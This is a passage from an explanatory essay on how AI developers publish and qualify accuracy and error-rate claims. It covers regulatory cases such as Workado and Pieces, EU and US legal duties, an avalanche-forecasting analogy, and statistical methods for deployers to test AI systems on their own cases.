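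Setting a pass mark for each concept matters because a reader could understand everything except the limitations and still get a high total score. The method is limited because someone who picks the correct answer minutes after reading may still act on the headline number a month later.

### Stated accuracy and trust

Experiments with AI predictions show why writers need to take such care with the headline number. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked laypeople to predict the outcomes of speed dates, then showed them a model's prediction and let them change their answer. The researchers varied both the model's stated accuracy and its actual accuracy on the dates that participants judged. They measured trust by how often participants switched to the model's prediction and how much they said they trusted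 it.

Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what people observed. A published accuracy rate can therefore change how people use a system, though their own experience can partly override it. Participants in the speed dating task learned the outcomes quickly, but a lawyer may not discover for months that a memo missed a case, so the published figure has longer to influence her.

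A later study, *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), asked people to judge how likely individual answers from a language model were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's own level of confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

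This suggests that a published average should not be the only way users learn how uncertain an answer is. A deployer can also display uncertainty when a user is deciding whether to rely on an answer. But Steyvers and colleagues had to derive the wording from the model's internal confidence, and expressing doubt at random would not help. Neither experiment tested a caveat about transfer, such as "this rate may not hold for your documents", so a publisher has to test its own caveat to know whether it works.

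### Testing a draft claim

The test can be small. The developer recruits people like the intended readers, such as managers who buy software for clinics, and randomly gives each of them either the bare claim or one of the draft versions. It then describes a deployment and asks each reader what error rate they would expect there, whether they would adopt the system, and what they would do first. The developer should set the pass mark before the test. If 90 of 100 readers answer a question correctly, the 95% confidence interval is still about 82% to 95%, and with 360 of 400 it narrows to about 87% to 93%.

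Questions about adoption matter most, because a reader can recall a caveat perfectly and ignore it. In the earlier example of 1,000 clinics, 900 would each gain 1 unit from an AI tool and 100 would each lose 12. If a caveat stops a share *s* of the 100 from adopting and deters a share *d* of the 900, the total effect is

*V* = 900(1 − *d*) − 1,200(1 − *s*)

Suppose that the developer tests three wordings and gets the following invented results.

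| Wording | High-error clinics stopped (*s*) | Other clinics deterred (*d*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 0% | 0% | −300 |
| Mild | 40% | 10% | +90 |
| Firm | 70% | 30% | +270 |
| Alarming | 90% | 70% | +150 |

The firm wording does best here, even though the alarming one protects more of the clinics at risk. A developer who gave more weight to patient harm could reasonably choose the alarming one. Survey answers also differ from actual spending decisions, so the totals are better for comparing wordings than for predicting adoption.

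### Keeping the caveat attached

A caveat only helps people who see it, so the simplest way to keep it with the claim is to put the range and the average in one short sentence: "Error rates ranged from 0.5% to 8% across ten customers, averaging 2%." A journalist who copies that sentence copies the spread too. People can much more easily leave out a footnote or a separate section on limitations, as happened with METR's statement of what it had not verified.

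The range should accompany the average wherever the average might be quoted. In a table, the cell can read "2.0 (0.5–8.0)". A chart can show ten dots instead of one bar, with the number of customers in the title, so that a screenshot includes this information. The sales team needs an approved short version of the claim, or it will write its own. A developer can also require resellers to quote the range whenever they advertise the average.

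The headline deserves the most attention because publishers often write the misleading version of a claim themselves, as the Met Office did with its "barbecue summer". Regulators may also judge the prominent number, as US authorities did with the accuracy claims of two AI sellers, Workado and Pieces.

A developer can test for this before publication with two groups of people. The first group reads the full claim and summarizes it in a headline, a slide or a two-sentence email. The second group sees only those summaries and answers the same questions as before. The developer should also have a few chatbots summarize the page, since many customers will read a machine-written summary. If most of the summaries include the 2% figure but few include the range, the developer should rewrite the claim and repeat the test.

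## Legal limits on published accuracy and safety claims

The legality of publishing a figure also depends on what readers conclude from it. In the United States, the FTC can act against a company whose claim is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the agency does not have to prove that the claim deceived anyone. The company must also have evidence for the claim before making it.

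A company can break both rules by advertising a true average. Suppose it measures 98% accuracy on one kind of text and advertises the figure to people who work with another kind. They will reasonably expect 98% on their own text, and the company has no evidence for that. Publishers therefore have a legal reason to check whether a figure covers every use they advertise. A developer that sells a document assistant to hospitals should either test it on hospital documents or make clear that it hasn't.

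### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. It aimed the product mainly at marketers, students and other writers, and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Until June 2024 it advertised 98% or 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

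The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleged that Workado had neither built nor trained the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and named it RoBERTa-academic-detector. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They then tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and posted all the results online. According to the FTC, Workado ran no tests of its own for marketing copy and took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text. The model's best accuracy on non-academic text in the students' tests was 74.5%.

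The FTC objected in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that the model could not reach 98.3% accuracy "for its intended purpose", which was checking the kind of text that Workado's customers submitted. The FTC did not dispute the figure as a measurement on research abstracts.

The FTC misdescribed a figure from its own complaint when it announced the settlement in April 2025. It put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, and an official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written non-academic text that the model detected. Accuracy, which the complaint defines as the share of all texts classified correctly, was 74.5%.

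The detector's accuracy for a given customer depends on how much of the text they check is AI-written. Suppose the 74.5% and 53.2% figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The model must then have classified about 95.8% of the human texts correctly, because 74.5 is the average of 53.2 and 95.8. It would wrongly flag about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. On the same assumption, the model would be 92% accurate for an editor who receives one AI-written article in ten, and 57% accurate for an editor who receives nine in ten. The 53.2% figure is the right one for a marketer who only wants to know whether the detector will flag AI-written copy, and the complaint compares the detector to a coin toss for that use.

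The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado may now make claims about how well a detection product works only if they aren't misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the FTC. The proposed order, which was to last 20 years, also required Workado to post a description of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

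The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and this case was settled before any judge had weighed the evidence, so it did not establish that Workado deceived anyone. The order also does not rule out aggregate claims. Workado could presumably still advertise the 98.3% figure for research abstracts written by ChatGPT, if the students' measurement is sound.

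### Pieces Technologies and the "severe hallucination rate"

The Texas attorney general and Pieces Technologies, a Dallas AI company, disagreed about whether the company's published hallucination rates were accurate. Pieces sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000.

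Those two limits are the same number, so a hospital would need to know how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one, and what unit Pieces had counted, such as summaries or individual statements. The company had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would mean 54. If the rate applied to individual statements, and each summary contained twenty, the total would be 1,080.

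Such a low rate is also hard to prove. Even if a company found no severe hallucinations, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 per 100,000. At five minutes per summary, that is 25,000 hours of work for someone qualified to spot the errors.

Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the settlement on 18 September 2024. His office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived" hospitals. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* also quotes an allegation that the claims "may have violated" the state's law on deceptive trade practices. The Texas Attorney General's press release went further, stating that an investigation "found that Pieces made deceptive claims" that put the public interest at risk. The parties filed the agreement in a district court for approval (Holland & Knight, 2024). They settled without a trial,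 so the statement in the press release is still the state's allegation.

According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*, the agreement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the result, unless it hires an independent auditor to assess its products and keeps its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings.

Disclosure is more useful than an audit for judging whether the rate fits a hospital's own records. The hospital might learn, for example, that "severe" covers only errors that would change a patient's treatment. An auditor can catch calculation mistakes that a hospital couldn't find from a definition, but the audited average may still come from very different hospitals. Under either option, Pieces must give customers documentation of the product's intended use, its known limitations and the misuses that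 make errors more likely, along with what they need to monitor for patterns of inaccuracy. These terms do not require it to publish how much the rate varies between hospitals.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement printed in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it objected that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products and that nothing indicated a risk to the public. The agreement concerned only how Pieces reported hallucination rates, using a system for classifying errors by severity that had taken several years to build. No industry-wide system existed for hospital summaries. Pieces also stressed that it had paid no penalty, and that the agreement expires after five years and the state can rescind it after one.

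The lack of a standard weakens the state's case. Without a shared definition of "severe", an investigator can't easily show that a rate is wrong, and the attorney general announced no rate of his own. But it also gives the seller more reason to print its definition beside the number, because buyers have no standard to consult.

### Duties in the EU, California and New York

The FTC and Texas acted after companies chose to advertise a figure, but the European Union's AI Act makes some figures compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 15, the provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, must state the system's accuracy levels and how they were measured in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy that a deployer can expect and "any known and foreseeable circumstances"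 that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used.

A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is the provider of that tool, so it can't meet these duties by copying the model's benchmark score. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional material. Advertising the tool for hiring nurses therefore helps determine which uses the stated accuracy has to cover.

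If these rules applied to the hypothetical developer with ten deployments, publishing only the 2.0% error rate would not be enough. A developer that knew its assistant made more errors on scanned documents would have to say so. The statement "performance may vary" would not meet this requirement, because it does not specify any circumstances. However, the articles do not require a prediction interval, so the developer might comply without revealing that its customers' error rates ranged from 0.5% to 8%.

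The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It forbids developers of the models trained with the most computing power to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The rule therefore applies to a "low" rating for weapons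 risk but not to a legal research tool's hallucination rate.

Reporting an average could also break this rule. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten stages of making a weapon and reports that it helps little on average, knowing that it helps a great deal with the hardest stage. That statement could be misleading even if the average is correct. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, even if they later prove wrong. For large developers, the penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

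SB 53 also allows developers to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it requires, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow. They must also keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, similarly barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the safety documents it required. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, so developers should work from the amended text. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

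### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a broader theory of how AI companies deceive people about accuracy. President Trump had ordered it to address state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) argues that customers expect objective and accurate answers, so a company may deceive them if it distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The opening paragraph of the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (reprinted by Compliance Alliance, 2026) applies this argument even to a company that is trying to obey a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. A company could avoid deceiving customers by making clear that it prioritizes other aims.

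Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the FTC's earlier initiatives, which largely concerned claims about AI capability, as in Workado's case. The proposal would add little protection against a misleading average. A critique on Mondaq points out that the FTC excuses hallucinations as technological limitations, even though developers partly control how often they occur. For example, a developer can make a model express uncertainty more often, which reduces false answers but leaves more questions unanswered. If the developer publishes a hallucination rate without the share of unanswered questions, readers cannot see this tradeoff.

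Other critics doubt that accuracy is a coherent standard for language models. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that accuracy is easy to understand for a medical classifier, whose output can be compared with a known diagnosis. They argue that a language model can get individual facts right or wrong, but that accuracy does not apply to its behaviour as a whole. This is a good argument against the claim "our model is accurate", but a much weaker one against a rate with a stated scope. Magesh and colleagues, for example, found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of their legal questions accurately, and that rate is meaningful because they fixed the questions and defined a correct answer.

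Several critics also object on free speech grounds. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that the FTC can't police claims of objectivity without judging the content of speech. They note that its chairman declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" in 2004 for this reason. They also argue that the disclosures a company would need to avoid liability are unconstitutional compelled speech. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, is more sympathetic. He agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives materially different from what those people would expect, but he thinks other parts of the proposal depart from established law.

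Even the opponents leave the FTC considerable power over specific advertising claims. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories accept the FTC's authority over AI companies' marketing. Szóka and colleagues cite a 1967 case in which the agency ruled on a publisher's promise that readers of a health book could prevent most diseases. They concede that a similar promise from an AI service might be open to challenge. Under either view, the FTC would probably still have authority over claims about a commercial detector's measured accuracy rate.

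Comments closed on 31 July. By early September the FTC had not finalised the proposal or said when it would, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*. A final policy statement would explain how the agency reads existing law but would not have the force of law.

### Claims made to investors

Investors in companies that raise money from the public may also sue over exaggerated claims about AI, known as "AI washing". Bongiorno, Lewis and Atkins (2026) observe that complex technology and intense market interest can encourage companies to emphasise what their products can do and play down the obstacles.

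Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits a company from making a false statement of material fact or leaving out a material fact when the omission makes its other statements misleading. For example, a company might tell investors that its phone agent resolves 95% of calls without human help. If it measured this on one customer's simplest calls and knew that the rate elsewhere was 60%, the claim could be a fraudulent half-truth. Investors would have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, whereas the FTC can act without proving intent.

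A company with no separate duty to disclose a resolution rate takes less legal risk by not publishing one than by publishing one and explaining it badly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b)'s ban on misleading statements.

### Better caveats or fewer figures

Liability could lead developers to explain their figures more carefully, or to stop publishing them. A developer might replace "fails on 2% of tasks" with vague praise such as "highly accurate", because the FTC generally does not pursue "puffery", which Szóka and colleagues describe as claims that nobody can objectively verify.

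Suppose a developer is choosing between three claims, with these invented figures.

| Claim | Extra profit | Chance of a successful legal case |
|---|---|---|
| "Fails on 2% of tasks" | $1.0 million | 10% |
| The 2% average with its range and conditions | $0.7 million | 1% |
| "Highly accurate" | $0.6 million | 0% |

If losing a case costs *L* million dollars, the developer's expected profit in millions is 1.0 − 0.10*L* if it publishes the bare figure, 0.7 − 0.01*L* if it adds the range and conditions, and 0.6 if it publishes no figure. Publishing the bare figure is most profitable when *L* is below about 3.3, and adding the range and conditions is most profitable between 3.3 and 10. Above 10, the developer does best by publishing no figure, so greater liability improves the claim only up to a point.

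Lawmakers can raise that upper limit by protecting careful claims. If the chance of losing a case over the full claim fell from 1% to 0.2%, the developer would keep publishing it until *L* reached 50. California's good-faith exemption helps reduce this risk, as does the Texas settlement, which gives Pieces two clear ways to advertise a metric lawfully. The EU instead requires providers of high-risk systems to declare an accuracy level, so they can't just say "highly accurate".

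The two American cases support both predictions. Neither regulator told the company to stop publishing figures, and Workado's order gives the company a reason to gather better evidence. But Pieces had published a figure for severe errors in a field with no agreed way to classify them, and a rival that promised only "high accuracy" would have given investigators less to test. The effect also depends on which legal theories the government pursues. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* describes how the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing company, as part of a move away from theories that might burden innovation, but continued to pursue deceptive claims about AI performance.

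Fear of liability can also lead providers to publish too many caveats. A provider worried about Article 13 could list forty circumstances that might affect accuracy, from poor lighting to unusual surnames, and leave deployers to guess which ones matter. The list would be more useful if it put the circumstances with the largest known effects first and gave the error rate for each, for example "2% on typed documents and 7% on scans".

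## Helping deployers and users find the rate for their own case

A hospital still has to find out how often an AI system fails on the hospital's own records, however carefully the developer words the published average. Avalanche forecasters have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They rate the danger for a whole region, warn skiers not to assume the rating holds for any particular slope, and teach them how to judge individual slopes.

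### How avalanche services rate a region

European avalanche services share a five-level danger scale: low, moderate, considerable, high and very high. According to *Determination of the avalanche danger level in regional avalanche forecasting* (2025), published by their association, EAWS, forecasters choose a level by judging how little it takes to trigger an avalanche at weak spots in the snow, how common those spots are, and how large the avalanches could be. A single slope can't have a danger level, because the frequency of weak spots is a property of an area. EAWS therefore requires the area to be large enough to contain a variety of avalanche terrain.

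One avalanche danger level can cover different situations. SLF's *Danger levels*, from the Swiss national avalanche service, distinguishes two kinds of "high". In "road high", very large natural avalanches may reach roads. In "skier high", people can easily set off medium and large avalanches in many places, but few or no roads are at risk. A road manager can't tell from the level alone whether to close a mountain road. Forecasters also disagree about which level to assign. For one combination of factors that usually means "considerable", 34% of the forecasters in a survey preferred another level, and EAWS prints the alternative in brackets in the table that forecasters use.

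The Swiss bulletin therefore gives the altitudes and slope directions where the danger level applies, such as north-facing slopes above 2,200 metres, and the type of avalanche problem. SLF's *The avalanche bulletin* advises readers to assume a similar but more favourable situation on other slopes. But SLF's *Capabilities and limitations of the avalanche bulletin* warns that forecasters can't assess individual slopes and that users must do so on site.

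Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk*, compared 784 avalanche accidents with more than 2.1 million points from skiers' GPS tracks over 14 winters. The risk quadrupled from low to moderate danger, and again from moderate to considerable. At moderate and considerable danger, it was also nearly six times as high on slopes with the directions and altitudes stated in the forecast as on other slopes. A skier who ignores direction and altitude can therefore misjudge the risk by more than a skier who gets the danger level wrong by one step.

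A regional rating can predict something about slopes even though it can't describe any single slope. Winkler and colleagues argue that the rating must correlate with conditions across a huge number of points, or it would be no better than a random guess.

### From the region to one slope

The leaflet that SLF (2022) produced with Swiss mountain-sports organisations has skiers consider the conditions, the terrain and the people in the group at three stages: at home, on arrival, and at each difficult slope. For planning at home, it includes a simple procedure called the graphical reduction method:

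1. Take the danger level from the bulletin.
2. If the slope lies outside the stated directions and altitudes, lower the level by one.
3. Find the steepest part of the slope, using sections about 20 metres square. At low levels only the area near the track counts, but at high levels the whole slope and the ground below it do.
4. Look up the combination of level and steepness on a chart, which classifies the danger as slight, elevated or high. Inexperienced skiers should avoid anything above slight.

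The accident data suggest that the second step is slightly cautious, since a sixfold difference in risk is larger than the fourfold difference between levels.

At the slope, the skier replaces the regional rating with observations. They check whether the snow has a weak layer under a slab that could spread a fracture, whether an avalanche would carry someone over a cliff or bury them in a hollow, and how many people would be exposed at once. Recent avalanches or cracks shooting through the snow are warning signs, and a skier who is still unsure should turn around.

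The chart does not work for avalanches in which the whole snowpack slides on smooth ground. In a newer edition of the leaflet, *Caution avalanches!*, Harvey, Dürr and colleagues (2026) warn that the leaflet isn't self-explanatory and requires prior knowledge or expert guidance. AI developers face the same difficulty if they send a test protocol to a clinic where nobody has testing experience.

Rule-based methods like this one also came from accident records, without data on safe trips. Winkler and colleagues cite an estimate that the methods reduce accidents by 60% to 90%, but accident records can't show how many safe trips the same rules would forbid. A deployer who records only AI errors has the same problem. Ten errors could mean an error rate of 10% in 100 tasks or 0.1% in 10,000, so the deployer also has to count the tasks that went well.

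### What skiers remember and do

*Retention and Use of Avalanche Forecast Information* (Trachsel, Eberli and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 219 people at Swiss trailheads and ski areas in the winter of 2022–23. About four in five had read the forecast. Among these readers, 90% knew the danger level and 44% could name the avalanche problems. Only 24% could identify which of three example slopes the level applied to, and among group leaders the share was about a third.

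In a separate online survey of 3,403 people, 80% said they always checked the directions and altitudes. The two groups were different, so the gap is only suggestive. Trachsel and colleagues also could not tell whether the skiers had forgotten the information or failed to apply it. Either way, most of the skiers set out unable to use a detail associated with a sixfold difference in risk.

Skiers respond to the headline danger level. *Tracking the slopes* (Schäfer, Techel and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which higher forecast danger led people to choose less serious terrain but did not seem to keep them at home. In the paper's own data, from a ski-touring website and GPS tracks, people looked up more routes in dangerous areas during extreme weather than they went on to ski. The tracks were grouped by region, so they can't show whether these skiers assessed individual slopes or just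 picked gentler ones.

Trachsel and colleagues suggest giving skiers more help applying the forecast. They mention Skitourenguru, a website that combines the current forecast with terrain data to rate specific routes. An AI developer could similarly offer a calculator where deployers enter their mix of documents and get an expected failure rate, so they don't have to find the right row in a system card.

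### A local test, step by step

A calculator still depends on the developer's cases, so a deployer with much at stake needs to test the system on its own cases. Reynolds describes how a hypothetical law firm in Ontario would do this. The firm wants an assistant that searches a legal database and drafts one-page memos on two employment questions: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. A lawyer will review every memo.

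1. **Define the eligible cases.** The firm accepts requests in English, under Ontario law, that include the relevant dates and facts and ask one of the two questions. It writes this rule down so that nobody can drop a difficult request later.
2. **Freeze the configuration.** This includes the model, the version of the database, the search settings, the prompt, the citation checker and the instructions to reviewers.
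3. **Fix the tolerated failure rate before seeing any results.** The firm will accept serious defects in fewer than 3% of reviewed memos. It also sets a "red line": no final memo may contain a citation that leads nowhere, however good the other memos are.
4. **Sample each type of case separately.** The firm develops its prompt on older files, then tests on 200 later requests of each type, taking only one from each client's file.
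5. **Prepare the answers first.** Two lawyers independently list the cases that each memo must cite, before anyone sees the assistant's output. Otherwise they might accept whatever it happened to find.
6. **Score the work before and after human review.** The scorers don't know which version they are reading. The final score gives the rate that matters to clients, and the difference between the two shows how much the lawyers contributed.
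7. **Retest when the system changes.** A new model, database, prompt or review procedure can alter the rate.

As a stress test, Reynolds also has the assistant write a second memo for each request, with similar but irrelevant cases inserted near the top of its search results. The correct answer stays the same, so extra defects would suggest that the assistant relies too heavily on the order of the results. A hospital could run a similar test by adding another department's notes to a record.

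The 3% tolerance is a judgement about the consequences of errors, and the firm has to justify it. A missed case in an internal memo may waste an hour of work, while the same error in a court filing could cause a client to lose their claim. The firm records the lawyers' review time separately because no single way of weighing minutes against defects would suit every decision.

### How many cases to test

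Suppose a deployer tests *n* independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 300 clean cases, the bound is about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

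Each failure increases the number of cases needed:

| Failures found | Cases needed to support a rate below 3% | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 | 157 | 473 |
| 2 | 208 | 628 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good system can easily fail a test that small. With 200 cases and a tolerance of 3%, a system passes only if it fails at most once. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing. With 400 cases, it can fail up to six times, and its chance of passing rises to about 89%. A deployer should do this calculation before the test, or it may spend months on a study that was unlikely to give a clear answer.

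The formula also assumes the cases are independent. If a clinic checks ten letters for each of 30 patients, one confusing record could cause errors in all ten. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 letters carry as much information as about 107 independent ones, and finding no errors would support an error rate below 2.8% instead of below 1%.

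Checkers miss some errors. If they catch only half of the serious errors, a bound of 1% on the errors they can find becomes 2% on all serious errors. The deployer can estimate the share that checkers miss by planting known errors in the sample.

### Three possible verdicts

Reynolds constructed these results to show how the firm would apply its rule. They don't describe a real product.

| Requests and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound | Dead citations left | Verdict |
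|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Pass |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Fail |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Fail |

A claim fails if a dead citation remains or the lower bound on the defect rate is above 3%. Otherwise, it passes if the upper bound is below 3%, and is unresolved if not. With no dead citations, 0 or 1 defects in 200 cases is a pass, 2 to 10 is unresolved, and 11 or more is a fail. The unresolved range is wide, which is a reason to plan for more than 200 cases.

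The firm may use the assistant for termination clauses, with the tested review procedure, but not for notice periods. It cannot skip the review, because 19% of the termination drafts had a defect before review. The same written procedure reduced the number of defective memos by 97% for termination clauses (38 to 1) but by only 65% for notice periods (52 to 18). Anyone who applied the lawyers' success rate on termination clauses to notice periods would have badly underestimated the remaining errors.

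The stress test on termination clauses found two defects in 200 cases, which puts the upper bound just above the 3% limit. Pooling these with the ordinary results would give 3 defects in 400 and an upper bound of about 1.9%, but that figure would no longer measure how well the assistant handles irrelevant cases. The firm might also be tempted to keep adding cases until it passes, which would take only eight more without a defect. But a firm that can stop whenever the results look good will approve bad systems more than 5% of the time, so it should fix the size of any follow-up test in advance.

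Even the pass has a limit, since finding no dead citations in 200 memos supports a rate below 1.5%, not zero.

### The Epic sepsis model

One well-known figure that did not transfer came from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. Hundreds of US hospitals used its model to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model on records from three health systems and told customers that its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

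*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the flagged stays, 12% involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

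Part of the gap may come from how sepsis was defined, since Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition and criticised Epic's reliance on billing codes. Epic objected that they had not tuned the model locally, as a hospital should before using it. But if the model needed tuning to perform well, a hospital that had not tuned it could not expect the published AUC.

In 2022 Epic overhauled its sepsis model, changed the definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before use. A study of the original model at nine hospitals in one network found that its performance varied widely and was worse where patients had more cancer and other chronic illness. In a randomised trial at a Cleveland emergency department, patients got antibiotics sooner when staff saw its alerts, so a model that ranks patients' risk poorly can still help if staff respond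 well to it.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on when its predictions are made. In 2024, Michigan researchers reported in *NEJM AI* that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was close to chance for predictions made before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from predictions made when doctors already suspected an infection and least needed an alert. A hospital that tests such a model should count only the alerts that arrive early enough to change treatment.

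A random sample may include too few cases of a rare condition to estimate a model's detection rate precisely. A random 300 stays at Michigan would have included about 20 with sepsis. If there were 21 and the model caught 7, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 15% to 57%. Deliberately sampling 200 sepsis stays would narrow the interval to about 27% to 40%, assuming the same detection rate. A separate sample of other stays could measure false alarms.

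### What developers can supply

A developer can make local tests cheaper even though it can't see its customers' cases. The most useful thing it can publish is the failure rate for each type of task, because a deployer can combine these rates according to its own mix. Suppose a document assistant fails on 2% of typed documents and 7% of scans. A clinic whose records are 40% scans can expect a rate of about 4%:

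0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 7% = 4%

This is only a starting estimate, because the clinic's scans may be worse than the developer's, but it shows why the clinic should sample typed documents and scans separately. Lists of known failure conditions help in the same way, and EU law will require the instructions for high-risk systems to include some of them.

Reynolds also wants developers to share their test questions, prompts, tool settings and scoring rules. A deployer could then run the same questions through its own installation before spending money on local cases. If the results differed sharply from the developer's, the deployer would know that something in its setup had changed the system's behaviour. It would still have to test the system on its own work even if the results matched.

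Deployers also need to know when a test result no longer applies. A developer can let them stay on a fixed version, announce changes to the model or its safeguards in advance, and say which changes are likely to affect earlier results. If the developer replaces the model without notice, a deployer may have to limit the system to low-stakes work. Deployers should also report failures that the developer's tests missed.

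### Predicting success on a single task

A local test gives a rate for a type of case, but a doctor with one record wants to know whether the model will fail on that record. A benchmark score is the same for every record, so predicting which ones the model will fail on requires features that differ between records. For the law firm, Reynolds suggests using the number and age of the legal cases the assistant retrieved, and whether appeal courts have disagreed.

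In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined 18 scales for what a task demands, such as specialist knowledge or the length of the reasoning. The scales were meant to apply across many kinds of task. The researchers had a language model rate about 16,000 benchmark questions on them, then used the ratings and the results of 15 models to train a program to predict whether a given model would answer a new question correctly. For leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, about 88% of the predictions were right. They were also more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task than predictions based on the wording of the questions.

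That 88% is itself an aggregate figure. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 85% of the time. A deployer would learn more by checking whether the predictions separate risky cases from safe ones, and whether cases with a predicted 10% chance of failure fail about one time in ten. The study also used benchmark questions rather than requests from real work.

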